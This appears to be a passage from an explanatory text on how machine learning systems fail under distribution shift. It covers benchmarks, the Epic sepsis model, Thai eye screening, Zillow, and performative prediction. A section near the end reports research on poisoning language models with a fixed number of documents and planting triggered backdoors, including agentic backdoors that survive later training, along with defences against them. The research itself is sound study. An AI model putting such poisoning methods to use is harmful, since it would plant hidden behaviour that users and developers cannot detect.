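The weighted average is roughly as uncertain as a plain average over 3,600 scans. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a still wider margin of 6.8 points, because a single mistake can now count as 5. Bounding each group separately, as above, gives a margin of 2.9 points, but that works only when the hospital can identify the groups.

More often, the hospital has to estimate the weights from unlabelled data, and a few cases can dominate. Suppose the old and new blood readings both follow a bell curve with an average of 100, but the standard deviation is 10 for the old readings and 15 for the new ones. A patient with a reading of 100 has a weight of 0.67, while one with a reading of 140 has a weight of 57. Kouw and Loog note that the variance of the weights becomes infinite once the new variance is more than twice the old, as it is here. A classifier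 trained with such weights may depend almost entirely on one unusual patient.

Importance weighting fails for inputs that the old data never contained. Suppose the new mix is 40% fixed scans, 40% portable scans and 20% scans from a third scanner that did not exist when the hospital collected its data. P_old is zero for scans from the third scanner, so there are no old examples to reweight. The weighted error is 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 32% = 13.6%, but this leaves out the third scanner's 20%, so the real error could be anything from 13.6% to 33.6%. The weights average 0.8 instead of 1, which is a warning sign, but many estimation methods force the average close to 1 to keep the weights stable, which would hide the problem. The hospital needs labelled scans from the third scanner, or a classifier that may decline to answer.

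Even when the old data contain every kind of input, weighting can make predictions worse if covariate shift does not hold. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a pair of examples, presented here with round numbers. In the first, readings at the old hospital are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Patients are ill below 85, healthy from 85 to 95 and ill again above 95, but the algorithm can only use rules of the form "disease below a cut-off". The best cut-off is 85, which is wrong for 5% of patients. A new clinic sees only patients with readings above 95, so the old rule is wrong for all of them. After weighting, the algorithm moves the cut-off to 100 and is right for every patient at the clinic.

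A second clinic has the same readings, but the relation between reading and disease has changed, so its patients are healthy. The old rule is always right there, and the weighted rule is always wrong. The labelled hospital data and unlabelled clinic readings are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show whether weighting will help.

### Weights and networks that fit every example

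In 2019 Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that importance weights may have little effect on large neural networks. The weights changed the networks' decisions early in training, but the effect faded later. Penalizing large network parameters partly restored it, but engineers had no principled way to choose a penalty that would produce the intended weighting.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, there are no mistakes left for the weights to multiply: zero errors on portable scans are still zero when each counts five times. The usual logistic loss never quite reaches zero, but for confident correct answers it is close to e^(−z), where z is the score in favour of the right answer. Counting an example nine times is then the same as lowering its score by 2.2, because

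9 · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − 2.2)).

A fixed difference of 2.2 matters when scores are around 3, but it matters less and less as further training pushes the scores up without limit. Theorists had already proved that if some linear rule classifies the data perfectly, training a linear rule approaches the same boundary whatever the weights.

In 2021 Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues showed that the loss is partly responsible for the problem. If the loss falls like 1/z instead, counting an example nine times is the same as dividing its score by nine, which still matters when scores are large. With losses of this type, weights did affect networks that fit all their training data. In 2022 Runtian Zhai and colleagues showed that for some very wide networks, many weighting schemes give nearly the same result as ordinary training unless a penalty is strong enough to stop the network from fitting the data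 fully.

These results concern training. For a network of any size, weighting the test results still gives the correct error for the new mix if the weights are right and the test scans were not used in training.

### Methods that look for what stays the same

Another approach is to change how the classifier represents its inputs. A network can learn to convert scans into a short list of numbers in which old and new scans look alike, while a classifier trained on those numbers still gets the old diagnoses right. This reduces the source error and the divergence, but *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Winston and colleagues, 2019) points out that these are only two of the bound's three terms.

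The third term, λ, can grow in the process. Suppose half the patients in each setting have tumours, and the network gives new tumour scans the same representation as old clear scans, and new clear scans the same representation as old tumour scans. The two settings then look identical, and the classifier makes no mistakes on the old scans but is wrong about every new one. For rules that use this representation, λ is 1. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives similar small examples in which the training objective is as low as possible and the target error is arbitrarily bad.

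Exact matching causes errors even without such a mix-up if the frequency of tumours has changed. If half the old patients had tumours and only 10% of the new ones do, a classifier that is perfect on the old scans will report tumours in half of the new patients, so it will be wrong about at least 40% of them.

Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses labelled data from several settings, such as different hospitals. It looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every setting. This classifier is meant to use the shape of a tumour, which means the same thing everywhere, and ignore a hospital's logo in the corner of the scan. The method assumes that some features keep the same relation to the diagnosis in all settings, including future ones, and that the training settings differ enough to reveal which features do not.

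Under these assumptions, predicting a number with a linear formula comes with a guarantee if there are more than twice as many training settings as measurements. With ten measurements, that means at least 21 hospitals. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) proved in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that classification needs stronger assumptions. If the stable features can take values in the new setting that never occurred in training, no algorithm can guarantee success.

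Invariance alone may also be too weak a requirement. If the shape of the tumour fully determines the diagnosis, a classifier that relies mostly on shape and slightly on the logo can be perfect at every training hospital. It then satisfies the invariance requirement, even though an unusual logo elsewhere could change its answers. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add a preference for representations that carry less information, which discourages the use of the logo. In experiments with coloured digits, where colour is a misleading clue, invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training by 50% when shape gave only part of the information about the label, but was no better when shape determined the label.

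### When matching the test distribution is not best

All of these methods try to make up for a difference between training and use. However, *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) proves that training on the test distribution is not always best, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist.

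In a simplified version of the construction, each input is a string of 100 bits, and a secret key of 100 bits determines the labels. Anyone with the key can compute any label quickly. To an algorithm that lacks the key, the labels look like coin flips, even after it has seen many of them. The exceptions are 100 special inputs, whose labels are the bits of the key.

If the test inputs are random strings, an efficient algorithm trained on the same distribution does little better than guessing, because each training example has a probability of less than one in 10^28 of being special. An algorithm trained only on the special inputs needs about 520 random draws on average to see all of them, after which it knows the key and can label every string correctly.

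The advantage depends on limited computing time. A moderate number of random examples contains enough information to identify the rule, but no efficient algorithm can find the rule from them. Pérez-Guijarro also notes that the construction relies on a few examples being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether the same happens in more natural problems.

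## Distribution shift measured in benchmarks and deployed systems

The bounds for a changed distribution are too loose to predict how much accuracy a system will lose, so researchers measure the drop directly. Some test many models on an old and a new data set, which isolates the effect of the changed data fairly well. Others study a single deployed system, where a change in the data usually occurs alongside other faults.

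### A test set rebuilt by the original procedure

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's test photographs about ten years earlier. They took pictures uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time as the originals, and had online workers pick out those that matched each label. The accuracy of every model they tested was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images, now known as ImageNetV2. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

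Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because the margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point. Overuse of the old test set probably isn't the cause either. If engineers had fitted their models to its quirks, the newest models should have improved little on the new images, but each point gained on the old test came with 1.1 points on the new one. Reuse could still have contributed about equally to every model's drop, but Recht and colleagues think the two sets of images probably differ in difficulty.

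To show how easily that can happen, they built three test sets from the same pool of photographs. All three contained correctly labelled images and differed only in how many workers had picked each image as a match for its label:

| Selection rule | Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test set's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
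| The most often picked images | 93% | +2.1 points |

The headline result comes from the first set. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a bias in how that set was matched to the old one. Only about ten workers judged each image, so the share who picked it was a noisy measure. The new images also came from an unfiltered pool in which good matches were rarer, so a new image picked by 70% of workers was more likely to owe its score to luck than an old image with the same share. Correcting for this left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Most of the drop thus came from a small statistical mistake in a careful attempt to copy the old distribution exactly.

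### Why the models keep their order

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the ranking of the classifiers barely changed. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − t), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If difficulty also follows a bell curve and the new images are harder on average but equally varied, then for every classifier

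Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − c,

with the same constant c. Setting c to 0.33 comes close to the measured results for classifiers of very different quality:

| Classifier | Old accuracy | Predicted new accuracy | Measured new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (the best on the old test) | 82.9% | 73% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 43% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors (older than neural networks) | 35.1% | 24% | 24.1% |

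Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation. But it shows that a shift can lower every model's score by many points and still leave the old test useful for choosing between models.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similarly strong correlations between accuracy on the old and new data for many other shifts. Two of its tasks came from WILDS, a collection of datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021 to study shifts that arise in real use. One task is to identify animals in photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, and the other is to classify satellite images from later years.

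The correlation was weaker on a third WILDS task, Camelyon17, in which a network detects tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In Koh and Sagawa's tests, a standard network classified about 93% of image patches from the training hospitals correctly, but only about 70% from the new one. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied by several percentage points between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The new hospital could not have used accuracy at the training hospitals to choose the best of these networks.

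Accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy after a shift can even be negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. A model that reproduces wrong labels has to rely on irrelevant details, such as the background of a particular scan. Relying on them may do little harm while new scans resemble the old ones, but it can cause errors once the backgrounds change.

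Other models do better on shifted data than the usual trend predicts. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as the older network ResNet-101. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 scored 25.2%. A year later, Alex Fang and colleagues traced most of this advantage to the variety of CLIP's training pictures.

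That finding makes the comparison harder to interpret for today's language and vision models. Developers rarely disclose their training data, which may include sketches, tissue slides or even the test questions, so outsiders cannot tell which of two tests is new to a model. The cleanest measurements therefore come from older image models, whose training sets are public.

### Shifts in tables of data

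Photographs are a special case because they usually contain everything a person needs to name the object shown. A table about people or traffic leaves out much of what determines the answer. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 22 methods on five tabular data sets drawn from US census records, taxi trips and traffic accidents. They estimated how much of each loss in accuracy came from a change in P(Y|X), the relation between input and answer, and how much came from a change in the mix of inputs.

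They looked at 169 pairs of old and new settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The relation between input and answer accounted for most of the loss in at least 80% of them (the paper gives both 80% and 87.2%). These are their main examples, with R² showing how well a straight line predicts new accuracy from old, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly:

| Task and change of setting | Loss in points | Share from P(Y\|X) | R² |
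|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

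Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially by changing the mix of ages within California, to see what a pure change of inputs looks like. Accuracy on the original data predicted accuracy on the shifted data best in the two cases where the change in inputs caused most of the loss. The pattern is loose among the other cases, because the taxi data had the largest share of loss from changes in P(Y|X) but still showed a better fit between old and new accuracy than the accident data.

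In the income example, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The relation between the inputs and income differed most for graduates in management, business and education jobs. A manager with a degree may earn well over $50,000 in California and less in Puerto Rico, but the table has no column for the local economy. If it had one, the same difference would count as a change in the inputs. Importance weighting cannot recover accuracy lost to a change in the relation, but Liu and colleagues found that even a small set of labelled examples from the new place helped a lot.

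*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025), an expanded version of the work, covers eight data sets and 45 methods, with the same main finding. It also tests distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the worst distribution within some distance of the training data. These methods did no better than ordinary training. The choice of model class and training settings mattered more than the size of the shift the method was set to handle.

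The percentages in the table are estimates. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) points out that nobody knows the true distributions, so sample-based measures of each kind of shift can suggest what caused a loss but cannot prove it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a program that repeatedly scores each patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than ranking patients at random.

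Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. Among 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, or one in three. About 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

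The promised and measured AUCs differ partly because the hospital changed and partly because Epic and the University of Michigan team measured different things. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated their onset by when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently.

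Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They scored the same program on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, each time counting only the predictions made before a certain point:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
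| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The hospital and the program are the same in every row, so distribution shift cannot explain the fall. The program's inputs included antibiotic orders, which show that a doctor already suspects an infection. This is the same kind of leak as the blood pressure drugs that reveal a diagnosis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Early predictions are also harder for any program, because the record contains less data.

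Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published benefits for patients. In a randomised trial reported by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, emergency department patients received antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the model's warnings. A program can speed up treatment even if it mostly confirms what a doctor already suspects.

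Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient visits, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very ill. The model's failure in Michigan therefore had at least three possible causes (the definition, the leak and the mix of patients), and the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

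### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. For each, they found the alert score that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases:

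| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Alert score | AUC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

This time the measured AUCs largely matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. At every site, the new version did better than the old one, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits.

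But a hospital cannot just copy another's alert threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. In Michigan, this removed 30.1% of cases. The program caught 60% of the rest, or 42% of all cases if the excluded ones are counted as missed. The alerts may also have prompted the tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which would make the program look more accurate than it is.

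Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this last problem by running the program silently at three hospitals near Boston, without local tuning. They evaluated it in one analysis using a single score per patient, which was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86. When they instead tested how well each hour's score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62. At the alert score Epic recommended for a first trial, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

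Both results come from the same patients and program. The first counts each patient as one case, and the second counts each hour as a case, which is closer to what a nurse sees. Wong and colleagues found a smaller fall when they scored individual predictions, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Their figures are not directly comparable with those of Tuttle and colleagues, because their hospitals had tuned the program and Tuttle and colleagues averaged results from separate hours of the stay.

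A program that predicts the official onset of sepsis perfectly could still warn too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the official onset. At Emory, the new version's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before onset. However, clinicians treating patients often act later than those reading a case summary. Wong and colleagues also measured an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 for scores given before clinicians had ordered relevant tests or antibiotics.

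### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google had a program that could detect the disease with over 90% accuracy and was expected to give a result within ten minutes.

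Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics who used a Google program that screened images for disease. The program had learned from high-quality images and rejected any that were too poor to judge. Many clinics had bad lighting and little time for each patient. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused more delays, and one nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

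The assumption that failed was about the inputs, because photographs from a busy clinic differ from those the program had learned from. If it rejects a fifth of the images and is right about 90% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for

0.8 × 90% = 72%

of all images. The 90% figure can be accurate and still not describe what happens to the next patient.

Beede and colleagues studied how the program fitted into the clinics' work, though people sometimes cite this case as a failure of accuracy. Rejecting poor images was a sensible safeguard against misdiagnosis, but it led to extra journeys. A later trial suggests that the diagnoses were accurate. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 95% for severe disease among nearly 8,000 patients at nine Thai clinics.

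### Zillow's house price forecasts

Zillow, an American property website, also bought homes, made small repairs and resold them a few months later. This business depended on forecasting resale prices. In November 2021 Zillow told shareholders that it was closing the business. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It predicted a further loss of $240 million to $265 million the next quarter.

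The sum is consistent with the Fortune article *Why your A.I. is only as good as your data*, in which Vanian (2022) puts Zillow's write-off at over $500 million and blames an algorithm that was slow to adjust to a fast-changing market. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, similarly blamed prices that were much less predictable than the company had expected.

A shift of this kind is dangerous because it affects every forecast at once. Suppose a company buys 10,000 homes at $400,000 each, and its forecasts are typically off by 5%, or $20,000. If the errors are independent, most cancel out, and the total is typically off by √10,000 × $20,000, or $2 million. If the whole market moves and every forecast is 5% too high, the company loses $200 million. The company cannot tell from a low average error on past sales whether its future errors will be independent.

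The forecasts may not have been the only problem. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that managers had pushed offers up to buy more homes. Owners were also more likely to accept offers that were too high, so the homes Zillow bought were not a random sample of those it had valued. Neither the shareholder letter nor the press accounts separate the algorithm's errors from these decisions.

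A competitor, Opendoor, faced the same market and stayed in the business. Its chief technology officer told Vanian that the company retrained some models several times a day and had a committee of executives review the results every week. Opendoor still lost $1.4 billion in 2022, when rising interest rates cooled the market.

### New hospitals in 2026

Famous failures like these cannot show how often deployed systems fail. Researchers have more reason to investigate programs that people already distrust, and journalists to write about ones that failed, while companies prefer to publish their successes. Some failures also go unnoticed because many hospitals never check such programs on their own patients. Two medical studies from late 2026 had different results, and both results are less clear-cut than their headlines suggest.

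The first study tested a program that estimates the risk of delirium, or sudden confusion, partly from doctors' and nurses' notes. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, summarises the study, which was published in JAMA Network Open. The AUC was 0.94 at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where researchers developed the program, and 0.91 at Mount Sinai Morningside, without retraining. Patients at the second hospital were older and differed in several other ways. But both hospitals belong to the same health system, so their staff may write notes in similar ways, which makes the result weaker evidence that the program would work at hospitals elsewhere.

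After Morningside began using the program, the share of patients diagnosed with delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. Age does not explain the rise, because patients before the change were slightly older and should have had more delirium. About three in four alerts were false, and the study did not show that patients recovered better or went home sooner.

The second study tested a program, trained on Asian data sets, that sorts pregnant women by health risk. The test used 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, reports that the AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.865. The drop is large, but 0.865 is still higher than the first Epic model achieved at any of the four health systems.

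The move degraded the predicted risks more than the ranking. The predicted risks differed from the actual frequency of high-risk cases by an average of 4.5 percentage points on the original data and 23 in Nigeria. A clinic can often correct this by using a modest number of local records to adjust the predicted risks, without changing the order of the patients. Yesil notes that such recalibration helped, and that simple logistic regression was less affected by the move than the more complex program.

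Recalibration would not help the women with the highest blood sugar. In the top third, the AUC was only 0.581 (interval 0.430 to 0.732), so the program may have done no better than chance. It also flagged two thirds of the low-risk women in this group as high-risk. Being in the top third of 382 records does not mean a woman has diabetes, although Yesil describes the group as diabetic. The group contains only about 127 women, too few to measure the error precisely.

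Versions trained on one public collection kept an AUC of 0.920 in Nigeria, while versions trained on another fell to 0.816. The researchers also removed 1,987 duplicate records from their sources, because copies could otherwise have leaked into the test set and made the fall in Nigeria look steeper.

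## Inputs that respond to the model: attackers, feedback loops and recycled outputs

Sometimes the data change in response to the model. Fraudsters adapt to the filter a bank uses, and drivers who see a forecast of a traffic jam take another road. New scanners at a hospital also change the data, but they would do so for any classifier. The usual theorems assume that the distribution stays the same whichever rule the algorithm picks. When the distribution depends on the rule, a low error on data collected before the rule came into use guarantees little about the error afterwards.

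### How much corrupted data an algorithm can tolerate

In 1985 Valiant extended PAC learning to training data that an adversary has tampered with. Each example has a probability η of being the adversary's choice. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution and the state of the algorithm, and can supply any input with any label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost every model class, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε unless

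η < ε / (1 + ε).

For ε = 5%, less than 4.8% of the data may be corrupt. More examples or more computing power do not raise this limit.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 500 of 10,000 honest scans show an unusual shadow, and the class contains two rules that differ only on scans with that shadow, which one labels "tumour" and the other "clear". An attacker adds 500 scans with the same shadow and the wrong diagnosis. The file now holds 10,500 scans, of which 4.8% are corrupt, and the shadow appears 500 times with each label. The file would look the same if the opposite diagnosis were correct, so whichever rule is learned could be wrong about every patient with the shadow, or 5% of all patients.

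*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that random label flips impose no such limit if their rate stays clearly below one half. For malicious errors, Kearns and Li also show that choosing the rule in a finite class that disagrees with the fewest training examples achieves an error below ε, if the sample is large enough and the corrupted share is under ε/4, which is 1.25% in the example.

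The limit can be much lower if the algorithm learns only from positive examples. For rules that require a certain combination of features from a set of 21 yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li's limit falls to ε/20, which is 0.25% when ε is 5%.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

These results concern the average error, but some attackers want a model that works normally except when a particular phrase or mark appears. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and the phrase or mark its trigger. They use the term "poisoning" for planting corrupt training data.

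Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to attack a language model through its training text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and planted documents meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, about 1/30,000 of the 4.8% in Kearns and Li's limit.

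The two results are compatible because the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so the model's behavior after the trigger has almost no effect on its average error. If a hospital's test file contains no marked scans, the measured error is 5% with or without a backdoor, and the margin of 1.36 points is correct in both cases. But the mark's rarity among ordinary patients doesn't protect anyone, because the attacker decides when it appears.

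Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. Marked inputs are in effect a second learning problem. If the class contains a rule that is right on ordinary inputs and gives the attacker's answer on marked ones, and the algorithm picks a rule that fits every training example, then the learning guarantee also applies to the marked inputs. With a million candidate rules, about 1,700 marked examples are enough for the attacker to be 95% confident of success on at least 99% of marked inputs, whether there are 100,000 clean examples or 100 million.

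Some model classes lack the spare capacity to fit both the clean examples and the ones an attacker has marked. Manoj and Blum show that this is true of linear rules that must separate the two labels by a wide enough margin, provided the attacker adds enough subtly marked examples. The training error then stays above zero, which shows that something is wrong with the data.

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 examine hidden and general damage from poisoned data separately. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) reports that, in a simplified network, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs shrinks with the square of the poisoned share. Cutting that share to a tenth cuts the loss to a hundredth, while a strong enough backdoor trigger still works. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) examines only general quality.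 In its training runs, models got worse at predicting clean text roughly as a power of the poisoned share. To make a model worse at everything, an attacker therefore has to corrupt a substantial share of its data.

Gibberish is a mild harm, and Anthropic cautions that the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

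Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that carry out tasks on a computer. In the most successful version, the planted behaviour survived later training on clean data. It then appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 13% of triggered requests in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, and for 93% in the model with 4 billion. With a different kind of trigger, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. The models behaved normally on almost all other requests and did as well as clean models on standard benchmarks. However, the poison made up 0.1% of the training text, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents. All the models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grow.

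One defence does guarantee that a prediction will stay the same if the number of poisoned examples is small enough. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed splitting the training data into separate parts, training a classifier on each and taking a majority vote. One poisoned example can change at most one vote. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers predict "clear" and 300 predict "tumour", 199 poisoned examples cannot reverse the result. But each classifier learns from only a thousandth of the data, which makes the method impractical for large language models.

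### Certificates for altered inputs

An attacker who cannot reach the training data may still change the inputs to the trained model. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image network give a wrong answer. A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration of a stated kind and size can change the model's answer for a given input.

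Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain one. The program makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if the winning answer has a probability p above one half, it stays the same for any change to the scan smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 1.16. The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar scans overlap heavily, so the vote can't differ much between them. At a distance of 1.16, the winner's share could fall from 99% to 50%, but no lower.

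The program must estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated probability. The estimate requires the copies to be independent draws from one distribution, which is unusually easy to ensure here because the program generates the noise itself.

The certificate's weakness is its definition of a small change. Take a grey scan of 500 by 500 pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, which the certificate covers. Brightening every pixel by 1/255, which nobody would notice, is a change of size

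500 × 1/255 = 1.96,

which it does not cover. Rotating the scan slightly or sticking a label on it can be a much larger change still. Such changes may or may not fool the classifier, but the certificate gives no protection against them.

The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of ImageNet test images against all changes of size up to 0.5.

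### Predictions that change the outcome

Data can respond to a model even when nobody means any harm. If a bank expects an applicant to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ, and call the model performatively stable if it is the best model for D(θ). Retraining it on new data from D(θ) then gives the same model.

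Companies often respond to changing data by retraining again and again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

In this formula, ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss must rise as the parameters move away from their best values. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

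Suppose the bank predicts one default rate for a group of borrowers, and the actual rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate. If the bank predicts 10%, the actual rate is 15%. The bank retrains and predicts 15%, and the actual rate rises to 17.5%. Further retraining moves it to 18.75% and on towards 20%, where the predicted and actual rates match. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Here ε is 0.5, and the distance to 20% halves each time the bank retrains.

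If borrowers react more strongly, so that the rate is 10% plus 1.2 times the prediction, ε is 1.2 and the condition fails. With each retraining, the prediction rises, from 10% to 22%, 36%, 54% and eventually 100%. In other cases, retraining makes the predictions alternate. If every driver avoids a road when an app predicts a jam and takes it when the app predicts none, each forecast is wrong, and retraining on the latest result produces the opposite forecast, which is also wrong.

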